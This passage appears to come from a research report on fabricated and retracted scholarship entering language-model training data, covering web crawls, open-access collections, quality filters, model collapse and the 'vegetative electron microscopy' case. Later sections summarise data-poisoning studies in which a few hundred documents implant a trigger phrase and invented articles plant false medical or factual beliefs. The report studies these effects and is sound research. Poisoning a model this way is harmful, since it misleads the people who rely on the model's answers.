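A DOI's registration time shows only that the record existed by then. A DOI registered in March 2026 for an article dated 2021 might mean that somebody backdated a new text or that a journal uploaded an old one. To tell which, a reader needs other evidence, such as a printed issue, a library's copy, or an older paper that cites the article. False dates could help fabricators because readers may assume that a paper from 2021 is too old for a chatbot to have written.

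The beginning of a DOI shows which organization registered it. Zenodo's DOIs begin with 10.5281, so if a supposed journal article has only a Zenodo DOI, someone with a Zenodo account uploaded it, and a publisher didn't register the DOI directly. That would be suspicious for a large international journal, but it may be normal for a faculty journal that can't afford Crossref membership.

### Review articles

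In the *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers, fabricated references were more common in review articles than in other papers. CIDRAP reports a rate of 16.7 per 10,000 papers for review articles, 57% higher than the 10.6 for other papers. In an interview with the Chinese journalist Lin (林, 2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"), Topaz describes these figures as counts of fabricated references.

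The figures of 16.7 per 10,000 for reviews and 10.6 for other papers are more likely rates of affected papers than of fabricated references. The whole audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2.47 million papers, or 16.4 per 10,000, which could be the average of the two rates only if about 95% of the papers were reviews. It found 2,810 affected papers, or 11.4 per 10,000, which fits if about one paper in eight was a review.

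Reviews may be more likely than other papers to include an invented reference because their reference lists tend to be longer, even if each reference is checked just as carefully. If reviews have 57% more references than other papers, length alone could explain the whole difference. Topaz mentions length, but also points out that authors often use AI to gather and summarize literature, which is when chatbots are likely to invent references. Neither the audit's published rates nor the interview separates the two causes.

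How much invented work gets into a review depends largely on whether anyone opens the sources. Someone writing a narrative review chooses what to discuss and can copy references from earlier reviews without reading the works. Authors may also overstate how carefully they check. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, some authors admitted pasting in entries unchecked, yet 86.7% of the group they belonged to reported verifying references.

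In a systematic review, a team searches several databases with a fixed query, screens the results against written criteria, reads the remaining studies in full and records their results. It may then combine those results statistically in a meta-analysis. Committees use such reviews to write clinical guidelines. An article that doesn't exist has no results to record, so an invented reference is very unlikely to affect the combined result if the team follows its method, though it may appear in the review's introduction or discussion.

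A fabricated trial can change the result of a meta-analysis because it reports numbers that can be pooled. Suppose five genuine trials with 100 patients each find no benefit from a treatment on average, and a fabricated trial with 300 patients reports a benefit of 0.4 standard deviations. The simplest kind of meta-analysis weights each trial roughly by its size, so the combined benefit is 300 × 0.4 ÷ 800, or 0.15. The standard error is about 0.07, so this benefit is statistically significant. Other methods would give a less certain answer because the trials disagree so much, and a careful team would ask why one trial stands out. A more modest invented result would be harder to notice.

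There is little evidence of how often this happens. Topaz told Lin that paper-mill articles have already entered systematic reviews behind clinical guidelines, but gave no count. Topaz also said that the team had not followed patients and so could not measure harm. Topaz told ThePrint that invented references already appear in systematic reviews. These are probably only repeated in the text, since there were no studies behind them to analyze. At the time of the audit, publishers had not corrected or retracted 98.4% of the affected papers, so a review team would have found no warning on most of them.

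*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of 400 papers that had been retracted for at least two years and found 397 of them in OpenAlex. Of these, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median number of these late citations was one, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. Some of the citing works may have discussed the retraction, but this is unknown because an attempt to check how they used the papers failed its own quality test.

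Studies of individual cases suggest that most citing authors don't mention a retraction. One study followed a trial of omega-3 supplements for a lung disease, which its journal had retracted for fraud 11 years earlier. According to Massive Science, 96% of the papers citing the trial did not mention the retraction, and 41% described the trial in detail without mentioning it. Chemistry World's *Citing withdrawn studies can lead to the persistence of discredited findings* reports a similar pattern for Scott Reuben, an anesthesiologist who faked data. More than half of his retracted papers were still cited long after the case became public, and only a quarter of those citations mentioned the retractions. In another case it describes, papers that cited a retracted article directly kept its findings in circulation, but papers that cited only those papers did not seem to pass the errors on.

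People who copy citations without opening the sources can spread invented references, which a search for the sources can expose. A clinician at Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England could not find two references from an article about the psychological effects of bowel surgery in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal, and asked the librarian Jessica Waite for help. Waite checked the journal issues where the two articles should have been and found different articles. She then searched for the rest of the list, and Retraction Watch reports that 12 of the 14 references did not exist.

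The author said she had mistakenly submitted a draft with the wrong reference list. She then supplied another with 21 references, of which Retraction Watch could verify four. All 25 references in a third list seemed real. The author said the article's claims had not changed. If a reference list can be replaced twice without changing a claim, readers can't assume that the claims came from the works on it.

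Mohammad Hosseini and the bioethicist David Resnik propose a stricter standard for reviews than for other papers. They argue, according to Naddaf and Quill, that references in reviews and bibliometric studies can serve as data, so citing nonexistent work to support a review's conclusions amounts to fabricating data. By that standard, an invented reference in a laboratory study's introduction would be less serious than one in a review's evidence table.

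### AI research tools

Research tools that search academic databases rarely invent references. Tay cites a 2023 thesis that found early versions of Scopus AI, Elicit and SciSpace did not fabricate references. Some newer tools also follow citations from one paper to the next. Those that rely on OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar should not encounter entries for works known only from citations, but they could still return a fabricated paper.

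Tests with retracted papers suggest that language models often fail to recognize unsound work. In a study described in *Dead Science Walking* (2026), ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. Ordinary questions about the subjects of those articles brought up retracted work much less often. *Dead Science Walking* also describes a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports, about 30 each on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns.

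Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified the articles as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. They produced only 28 false claims of retraction when given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 other articles.

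Even that low rate of false alarms would matter, because retracted papers are rare. If 20 of every 10,000 papers are retracted and a model identifies 18% of them, the best result in Thelwall's test, it would flag three or four retracted papers and about eight sound ones. Roughly two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. The famous cases Thelwall used were probably easier to identify than a retraction in a regional journal that nobody outside the country discussed.

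These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones that search the web may do better. Looking up a retraction is also much easier for a model than recalling it from training. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* found 397 retracted papers in OpenAlex, which had flagged 392 of them as retracted. A tool that searches OpenAlex could therefore warn about nearly all of them if its developers made it check for the flag.

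*Dead Science Walking* proposes scoring research tools on how they handle retracted work. The score is 1 minus the ratio of retracted papers a tool uses as support without a warning to all its supporting citations. A report with 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, would score 0.95. Most reports would score close to 1, so the measure is most useful on subjects where fraud is common. It doesn't penalize a tool for citing a fabricated paper that hasn't been retracted.

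## How fabricated papers get into training corpora

Scholarly text reaches language models through general web crawls, collections of open-access papers, and archives that publishers license to AI companies. The makers of the leading models do not publish their corpora in enough detail for outsiders to count the fabricated papers in them. In Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute says companies want to stay competitive and protect their methods. Researchers have measured open corpora instead. Commercial developers probably draw on many of the same sources, but outsiders do not know how those companies filter the text.

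### Web crawls

Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Its crawler copies pages that open without a login. No step checks whether a journal is genuine, so a hijacked journal gets in as easily as the journal it imitates.

Fabricated papers probably enter crawls mostly as abstracts. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov et al., 2026) notes that crawl pipelines mainly pick up web pages, such as an article's abstract page, and not the PDF behind it. Common Crawl also truncates long files, at about one megabyte until March 2025 and about five since then (Common Crawl, 2026). Many scanned articles are larger than one megabyte, and software often can't read a truncated PDF. The abstract, which states the invented finding, would still be in the training data.

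Nothing in this route removes retracted papers. Journals usually leave a retracted article online with a notice, but copies elsewhere may lack one. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* measured a similar problem with Internet standards, whose errors an official body corrects in public. The author searched a sample of FineWeb, a filtered English version of Common Crawl, for 2,321 of these errors. Sixty were still on pages crawled more than a month after the error was reported, and the corrected wording appeared for only two of them. The sample was about 1/150 of FineWeb, so the whole corpus probably contains many more. Errors in European Union law spread in the same way, and 113 of the 124 found on the web were on sites outside the EU's own. If corrections to law and Internet standards rarely reach the copies, a faculty journal's retraction notice is unlikely to reach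 them more often.

### Open-access collections

Developers also train models on collections of papers that are free to read. The Allen Institute for AI built one called peS2o, with about 40 million papers, from the database behind Semantic Scholar. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* matched it by title and year against 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. About 12,200 of them, or one in three, were in the corpus, and the share was 48% in health and biology. For 79% of the retracted papers in the corpus, nothing there mentioned the retraction.

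Many of these papers were not fabricated. Among the matches, 27% of the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results, 22% cited a paper mill or manipulated peer review, and 7% cited falsified or invented data. A notice can cite several reasons. Roughly 2,700 of the papers appear to have come from paper mills or manipulated peer review, fewer than one in 10,000 papers in the collection. The number of fabricated papers must be higher, because journals have not retracted all of them. The count of matches looks sound, since 145 of 150 sampled matches were correct, though an AI model did the checking and the author co-founded a company that sells related tools.

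The same study found that peS2o keeps almost no reference lists, with a references section in only three of 3,001 papers. An invented reference would therefore almost never reach a model through this collection, although a sentence that credits a finding to the invented work would. Zhao and colleagues worry that models will learn today's invented references, but this worry applies more to web pages that print the full list.

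*SciLaD* (Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) describes every step in building a newer collection. The team started from a June 2023 copy of Unpaywall, an index of free-to-read papers that have DOIs, and downloaded 31.7 million PDFs. Adding papers from arXiv, PubMed Central and the publisher PLOS brought the total to 35.3 million. Software separated each paper's text from its bibliographic data. To make a clean English version, the team kept documents that a language detector rated at least 80% likely to be English, applied rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, which check features such as word length and the presence of common words, and removed near-duplicates. About 11 million of some 20 million English papers remained.

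Foppiano and colleagues do not describe checking the journals or removing retracted papers. They also left out filters designed for web pages, because they expected scientific articles to contain less noise. Their snapshot predates the steep rise in invented references from mid-2024, but paper mills were already active by then.

Removing near-duplicates stops plagiarized papers only when they are close copies. The program breaks each document into runs of five consecutive words and drops one of two documents if at least 75% of their combined runs appear in both. Suppose a paper mill copies an article and replaces a fraction *p* of its words at random. A run survives only if none of its five words changes, so the surviving fraction is *s* = (1 − *p*)⁵, and the two documents share *s*/(2 − *s*) of their combined runs. That falls below 75% once *p* passes about 3%. If a mill replaced one word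 in 30 with odd synonyms, like the "counterfeit consciousness" that mills have used, both versions would get into the corpus.

Langlais and colleagues built the scientific part of Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), mainly from OpenAlex. They kept papers under three licenses that allow free reuse. They describe no step for removing retracted papers, though the OpenAlex records that list papers' licenses also flag nearly all retracted papers.

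Choosing free papers leaves out most subscription journals but admits predatory ones, which are usually free to read. *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (2026) cites research that estimates predatory journals published 53,000 articles in 2010 and 420,000 in 2014. Nobody has measured how many of those articles are in Common Corpus or SciLaD.

### Archives that publishers license

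In 2024 Informa, the parent company of Taylor & Francis, announced a $10 million agreement that gave Microsoft access to content from nearly 3,000 journals. Wiley has also sold access, and Elsevier and Springer Nature reportedly have similar deals. The companies have not disclosed any step that removes retracted papers from what they deliver.

This could matter a great deal for Wiley, whose subsidiary Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023 after paper mills exploited its special issues. A publisher knows which of its articles it has retracted, so it could leave them out of training data more easily than a web crawler could. But it can't leave out articles it hasn't yet retracted, which include nearly all the papers the *Lancet* audit flagged.

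Licensing deals involve large international publishers, so they add almost nothing from regional journals to training corpora. They probably add many of the papers that paper mills placed in indexed journals, because the mills' advertisements name those journals most often.

| Route | Example | Checks on entry | Are retracted papers removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | FineWeb | Language, form of the text, duplicates | No |
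| Open-access collection | peS2o | Language, length, form of the text | No; about 12,200 are present |
| Open-access collection | SciLaD | Language, form of the text, duplicates | No such step described |
| Open-access collection | Common Corpus | License, scanning errors, duplicates | No such step described |
| Licensed archive | Taylor & Francis and Microsoft | The journals' own peer review; the buyer's checks are secret | Not disclosed |

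### Which journals keep crawlers out

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they want to keep out. If reputable journals do this more often than weak ones, crawls will contain too much weak work. *Analyse de l’impact des restrictions d’accès à l’information scientifique*, Viseur's 2025 paper for the French-language conference INFORSID, compared sites on Beall's list of suspected predatory journals with sites in the Norwegian register. The register puts the best outlets in level 2, those that meet basic academic standards in level 1, and the rest, including popular magazines and some predatory journals, in level 0.

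| Sites | Number | Block GPTBot (OpenAI) | Block CCBot (Common Crawl) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beall's list | 1,153 | 0.18% | 0% |
| Register, level 0 | 4,129 | 3.39% | 1.89% |
| Register, level 1 | 7,276 | 7.04% | 5.36% |
| Register, level 2 | 542 | 27.37% | 15.08% |
| The 50 domains with the most journals | 50 | 48.39% | 19.35% |

Only about two sites on Beall's list blocked GPTBot. The last row is less certain because its percentages equal 15 and 6 out of 31, so Viseur's script probably got usable files from only 31 of the 50 domains. ScienceDirect, Elsevier's platform, blocked the script from reading its file.

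Viseur concludes that AI training data may contain too much weakly reviewed work, a problem he calls "validation bias". Assuming every site holds the same amount of text, the effect on Common Crawl looks modest. Sites on Beall's list make up 12.9% of the combined total of sites on that list and in levels 1 and 2, and this share would rise to 13.6% if CCBot obeyed every block.

One large platform may host thousands of journals, so the effect of blocking crawlers depends on how much text is blocked rather than the number of sites that block them. If weak journals publish a share *w* of scholarly text and reputable publishers block crawlers from a fraction *b* of the rest, the weak journals' share of the text left to crawl becomes *w*/(*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *b*)). When *w* is 10%, blocking a fifth of the reputable text raises that share to 12%, and blocking half raises it to 18%. Paywalls may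 matter more than robots.txt, because crawlers could never read most subscription articles beyond the abstract, whereas predatory journals are usually open in full.

Viseur also acknowledges that Beall stopped updating the disputed list in 2017 and that the study looks only at robots.txt, not licensed archives. Large companies can get the blocked articles through those archives, so smaller developers who can't afford licenses would be more exposed to any bias that blocking introduces into training data.

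The tilt may also help honest regional journals, since a university journal that wants more readers has the same reason to admit crawlers as a predatory journal that wants more customers. Viseur didn't count regional journals separately, so the results don't show how many block crawlers.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison for journals, and the nearest parallel is for news sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) that 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The rate for reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023, so Viseur's figures for journals may also be out of date. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute told Fast Company Middle East that he wasn't surprised misinformation sites would want crawlers to read them, and the magazine presents him as less certain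 that blocking harms models. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that 45% of C4, a widely used filtered crawl, came from sites whose terms of service now restrict crawling, and that the restrictions affect high-quality sources most.

This assumes that crawlers obey robots.txt, which is voluntary. According to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, many AI training bots now ignore it, which would reduce the tilt for the developers who run them. Some publishers have responded with services that detect and block bots. These can be stricter than robots.txt, and one stopped the Internet Archive from saving MIT Press pages.

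### What quality filters reward

Dataset builders discard most of the text they crawl. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that C4's builders filtered pages using lists of blocked sites and offensive words. Newer filters try to pick out good pages. To make FineWeb-Edu, a widely used selection from FineWeb, Hugging Face had a language model score several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate those scores and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher.

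No published test seems to show whether filters of this kind let fabricated papers through. The classifier scores a page on its text and can't check whether a trial took place, so a fabricated paper and a genuine one on the same subject should get similar scores. It may still reject most papers on a specialized subject such as wastewater chemistry, real or fabricated. Hugging Face's scoring favored material for primary and grade schools, and the classifier's developers warn that it may do worse on specialized text.

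The closest evidence concerns computer-generated nonsense pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied Nepenthes, a tool that website owners use to trap AI crawlers in a maze of such pages. Two of Common Crawl's monthly crawls had captured 36 of them. The researchers searched the 443 million documents that FineWeb, a training corpus, took from those crawls and found one Nepenthes page. Its sentences made no sense, but the language detector rated it English with 98.5% confidence.

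The filters therefore caught nearly all the gibberish but did much worse against poisoned documents, which attackers write to mislead a model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that these documents pass the filters at rates close to those of clean ones. A fabricated paper is fluent and well organized, so it probably resembles a poisoned document more than a maze page.

A filter that keeps genuine and fabricated papers at the same rate leaves the fabricated share unchanged. The share would rise if the filter kept papers in a chatbot's smooth English more often than papers in the awkward English of honest authors writing in a second language. For example, if 5% of a collection were fabricated and a filter kept 80% of the fabricated papers but only 40% of the genuine ones, the fabricated share would rise to 9.5%. These rates are hypothetical, but researchers could measure the real ones by running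 a public classifier on retracted paper-mill articles and on genuine articles from the same countries.

### Smaller languages

English makes up a little under half of Common Crawl's pages, by the organization's own counts in recent years. Indonesian and Turkish each make up roughly 1%, and Kazakh less than 0.1%. English has a larger share of the scholarly collections, at 77.1% of the papers that Foppiano and colleagues downloaded from Unpaywall and nearly 85% of the scientific documents in Common Corpus. Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish came next in SciLaD. The cleaned version of SciLaD leaves out every other language, which removes about seven million papers. It also has no articles without a DOI, which excludes many regional journals, even those that publish in English.

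Text in smaller languages also tends to be of lower quality. C4's multilingual version covers 101 languages, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* says many of them have too little text, and the data for less-resourced languages are much noisier than the English data. Langlais and colleagues cite an audit of multilingual datasets in which many were less than half usable text and 15 had no usable text.

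Larger collections are appearing. HPLT 3.0, built from Common Crawl and Internet Archive data, covers about 200 languages. A new corpus of seven South Slavic languages has 17 billion words, but according to Common Crawl, the corpus's builders found a growing amount of machine-generated text on the most prominent sites.

A small amount of fabrication can have a large effect on training data in languages with little text, such as Kazakh and Serbian. A thousand fabricated articles would make up more than 400 times as large a share of the Kazakh pages in Common Crawl as of the English pages. But paper mills seem mostly to target internationally indexed journals, many of which publish in English, so machine-generated web pages may be a bigger problem than fabricated papers for models learning Kazakh or Serbian.

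### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which Snoswell and colleagues found in several language models, can be traced to scanned journals. In November 2022, a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym *Paralabrax clathratus* reported the phrase in an article about removing ibuprofen from wastewater, on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that the chemist told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who investigates research fraud. Magazinov searched Google Scholar and found more papers containing the phrase, most with authors from Iran.

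Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a badly scanned 1959 article in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The article was printed in two columns, and on one page "vegetative" is in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the page joins them. Magazinov speculated that an AI model learned the phrase from the scan and produced it in text that fraudsters then copied. Snoswell and colleagues later found two 1950s papers in the same journal where the same scanning error could have produced the phrase.

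The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has a second origin. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used it in English captions and abstracts. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, so somebody probably misread or mistyped the word before translating it.

The team tested when models picked up the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by having them continue passages from the 1950s papers. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did so consistently. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. In one test, a version of GPT-3.5 gave the phrase 2.2 times the probability of the next most likely continuation.

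Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about each model's training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely route into the models. According to Freethink, they could do this for GPT-3 only because OpenAI had said that it used Common Crawl. More than 80% of the tokens in a 2020 model, apparently GPT-3, came from Common Crawl, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025). Viseur puts Common Crawl at 60% of GPT-3's training data. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI sampled its smaller sources more often than their size would suggest.

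The tests show that several models learned the phrase, but where they learned it is an inference. GPT-3 also trained on books and other web text, any of which could have contained the scans. The phrase may also have been in GPT-2's training data without GPT-2 retaining it, since GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters. GPT-3 could have learned the phrase from the scans, the Iranian papers, or both.

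Showing that models then spread the phrase is harder still. Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it by April 2025, and its use had grown since 2020. Authors pasting in chatbot text could explain that growth, but so could copying between papers and repeated translation errors. GPT-3 cannot have caused the phrase to appear in the 2017 and 2019 papers, which were published before its release.

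Searching the crawls from before GPT-3's training could test part of the explanation. This used to be impractical, and one earlier audit examined only 1% of Common Crawl's files for lack of hardware. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* describes an index for searching FineWeb, which includes older crawls. Finding the phrase there would show that Common Crawl contained it, but not that it passed OpenAI's filters.

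Investigators now treat the phrase as a sign of paper-mill work, and they sometimes have other evidence. Nicholas Wise of the University of Cambridge matched the ibuprofen article to a Farsi advertisement for places in its author list, and Springer Nature retracted it in 2024, citing a compromised peer review among other problems. Some cases are less clear. The publisher MDPI corrected another article to read "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier first defended the phrase in a 2024 paper as shorthand for electron microscopy of "vegetative structures", but later issued a correction. An honest author writing in Farsi could make the same one-dot mistake, so a corpus builder who deleted every paper with the phrase might discard genuine Iranian research.

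## Whether contaminated text changes what models say

Several models learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", so contaminated text can change what a model writes. Fabricated scholarship could make a model worse at everything, which researchers call model collapse. It could also lead a model to repeat false claims about particular subjects without getting worse at anything else, or to keep presenting a paper's findings as sound after a journal has retracted it. Model collapse looks unlikely at the contamination rates that audits have found. The evidence for false claims on narrow subjects is stronger, though nearly all of it comes from small models and from false text that researchers wrote for the purpose.

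### General decline

Model collapse became widely known in 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues published a study in *Nature*. They trained each new model only on the previous model's output, and quality fell. A model tends to produce common things often and rare things seldom, so rare things appear even less often in the next model's training data. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain small district, and each new model trains on 1,000 documents sampled from the last model's output. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the district. If none does, no later model in the chain can learn about it.

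Developers don't train each new model only on the output of earlier ones, because the existing web remains available. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write new stories, and then trained a fresh model. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on unseen stories rose with every generation. When they added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell.

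They also proved a version of this result for a simple linear model. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, generation *i* supplies only about 1/*i* of the data, and the error it adds shrinks as 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error levels off.

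Accumulating data slowed the decline of models trained on photographs of faces but didn't stop it, and later models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. The experiment with stories shows that keeping the starting text prevents decline, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written that text, and children's stories contain few rare facts to lose.

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict, so two teams could disagree about whether the same results show collapse. They forecast that overall performance will not fall catastrophically, because synthetic text accumulates alongside real text. They do expect models to lose some rare knowledge, though they say it is unclear how much or how quickly. Most of what regional journals publish is rare knowledge in this sense.

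Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, are more pessimistic. They argue that mixing in real data does not remove the problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. By "synthetic" they mean any data that follow a different pattern from the real data, which would include papers that people made up. In the simplest case they analyze, a model's error on real data is approximately

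σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

*n* is the number of training examples, *d* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, σ² is the noise in the data, *p* is the share of those examples that are synthetic, and *c*² is the error that would remain after unlimited training on synthetic data alone. Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second, so at some point more data stops helping.

The second term depends on the square of *p*, so it is tiny when *p* is small. At 1%, it is one ten-thousandth of *c*². At 0.27%, the share of references in PubMed Central that Zhao and colleagues estimate are invented, it is about 1/137,000 of *c*². Dohmatob and colleagues say that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, though *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1% when describing their work. Both figures matter less than they seem to, because the formula has no threshold. Any share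 above zero sets a minimum error, but a minimum this low would matter only once the ordinary error was even smaller.

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. When a third of the text was web pages that a model had rephrased, training on large amounts of data reached the same error five to ten times faster than with web text alone. When a third was textbooks that a model had written from scratch, the mixture eventually beat web text alone, but a mixture with two thirds did worse. An article that a paper mill makes by rewording a real one probably resembles the rephrased pages, and an invented trial is closer to the textbooks. But the lowest share of synthetic text Kang and colleagues tested was 33%, more than 100 times the rate of invented references in PubMed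 Central, and they trained only one generation of models.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a Llama model on synthetic mathematics problems, and its strong skills improved while its weak ones got worse. If factual knowledge behaves the same way, average performance could rise while answers about small countries got worse.

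Fabricated scholarship is very unlikely to cause a general decline by itself. References take up a small part of a paper's text, and known paper-mill articles are a tiny share of the open-access collection peS2o. Any general risk would come from AI-written text as a whole, most of which is unrelated to journals.

### False claims on narrow subjects

A model can give worse answers about one subject while its average performance stays the same, as Alber and colleagues showed in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, in about 2,000 invented articles, and the model's harmful output rose by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the researchers measured this with prompts meant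 to provoke harmful answers, and that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

The false vaccine articles made up 0.001% of the training text. Retracted papers from paper mills or manipulated review make up a larger share of peS2o, about 0.007% by number of papers, but they cover many unrelated subjects, whereas the vaccine articles all pushed in one direction. The effect was also modest, and a test designed to provoke bad answers probably finds more of them than ordinary users would.

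Researchers disagree about whether the number of false documents or their share of the text matters more, partly because they study different kinds of falsehood. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a rare phrase. A few hundred poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If this held for false claims in general, adding clean text would not dilute their effect. But no other training text indicated what should follow the rare phrase, so nothing counteracted the poisoned documents.

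Claims about the world usually appear alongside others that contradict them. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, trained models further on true and false versions of the same facts, such as whether the cheetah or the tiger is the fastest animal, and varied the proportion of false versions.

| False share of the statements | Questions on which the model preferred the false answer |
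|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55% |

The share of false statements clearly matters here. The paper's abstract gives a figure of more than 55% for shares from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results show it only from 90% upward. The extra training used only statements about the tested facts, so the rates would probably be lower with a corpus that also contained ordinary text.

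A model trained on two conflicting answers may retain both. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trained four models on facts with two incompatible answers. Its version of GPT-2 gave the two answers probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, compared with 0.66 for a fact with only one answer. Two users who asked the same question could easily get conflicting replies.

The number of documents still matters when a falsehood has to displace something the model learned earlier. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training an eight-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts. The measured rate of belief was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and only 32% with 500. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that implanting a false fact typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and more if the fact was implausible. The studies measure belief differently,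 so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that a single false paper would rarely change much.

Paper-mill findings are usually dull and plausible, which should make them easier for a model to absorb than the false facts in these experiments. A model is unlikely to have learned anything that contradicts a made-up result about one compound and one type of cell.

Models may also be more likely to learn falsehoods that are consistent with one another. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would give the right answer a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave it 59%. When the errors followed one consistent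 false rule, models of every size gave it less than half, between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes this small shortfall to the wrong answers being slightly shorter.

This is a distant analogy for scholarship, and one of Krestnikov's consistent errors did lose out to the truth. Still, it suggests that an invented reference is more dangerous when authors copy it exactly than when chatbots make up a slightly different version each time, because exact copies reinforce one another instead of competing.

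### What a false claim leaves behind

Direct questions may be a poor way to measure how false text has changed a model. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements that named the wrong capital for a country, and trained matched versions on correct statements. Asked directly, the misled models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In a guessing game, a fixed program picked a capital from eight cities based on the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Training on the false statements made the program pick the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often.

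The game also revealed effects that the direct test missed. At half the dose of false statements, some facts still passed the direct test, but the program chose the false capital more often. One model's accuracy in the game fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, far more than its choices of the false capital could explain, because muddled answers often led the program to choose a third city.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about a region. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts blamed arsonists and claimed that police had made more than 180 arson arrests in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fires, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting one. The researchers trained one set of models on the misleading posts, one on corrected versions and one on neutral text, then asked each for summaries and briefings about the fires. Models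 trained on the misleading posts claimed there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three for those trained on the corrected posts and one for those trained on neutral text. Only two of the twelve prompts mentioned arson.

Some of these models no longer gave the inflated number but still repeated the story of the arrests. A model trained on a fabricated trial might similarly omit the number of patients and the size of the effect but still state that the treatment works. Searching its answers for the paper's figures or title would then miss the influence. However, the posts made up 1.76% of the text in this experiment, well above the share of fabricated papers that researchers have measured in any corpus.

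### Thin coverage

Regional subjects could be more vulnerable to fabrication because models are trained on less genuine text about them. Models recall rarely cited papers less well, and they also recall rare facts less well, a pattern that *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found in every language studied. A fabricated paper on a well-documented disease is one of thousands on the subject, but one on a local crop may be among the few sources on that crop in a model's training data.

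This example uses invented numbers. Paper mills or careless authors produce eight fabricated papers about a local medicinal plant, which only 20 documents in the training corpus discuss, and another eight about a common painkiller, which 20,000 documents discuss. Within each set, all eight papers make the same false claim about safety. A quarter of the genuine documents on each subject address that question.

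| Invented example | Local plant | Common painkiller |
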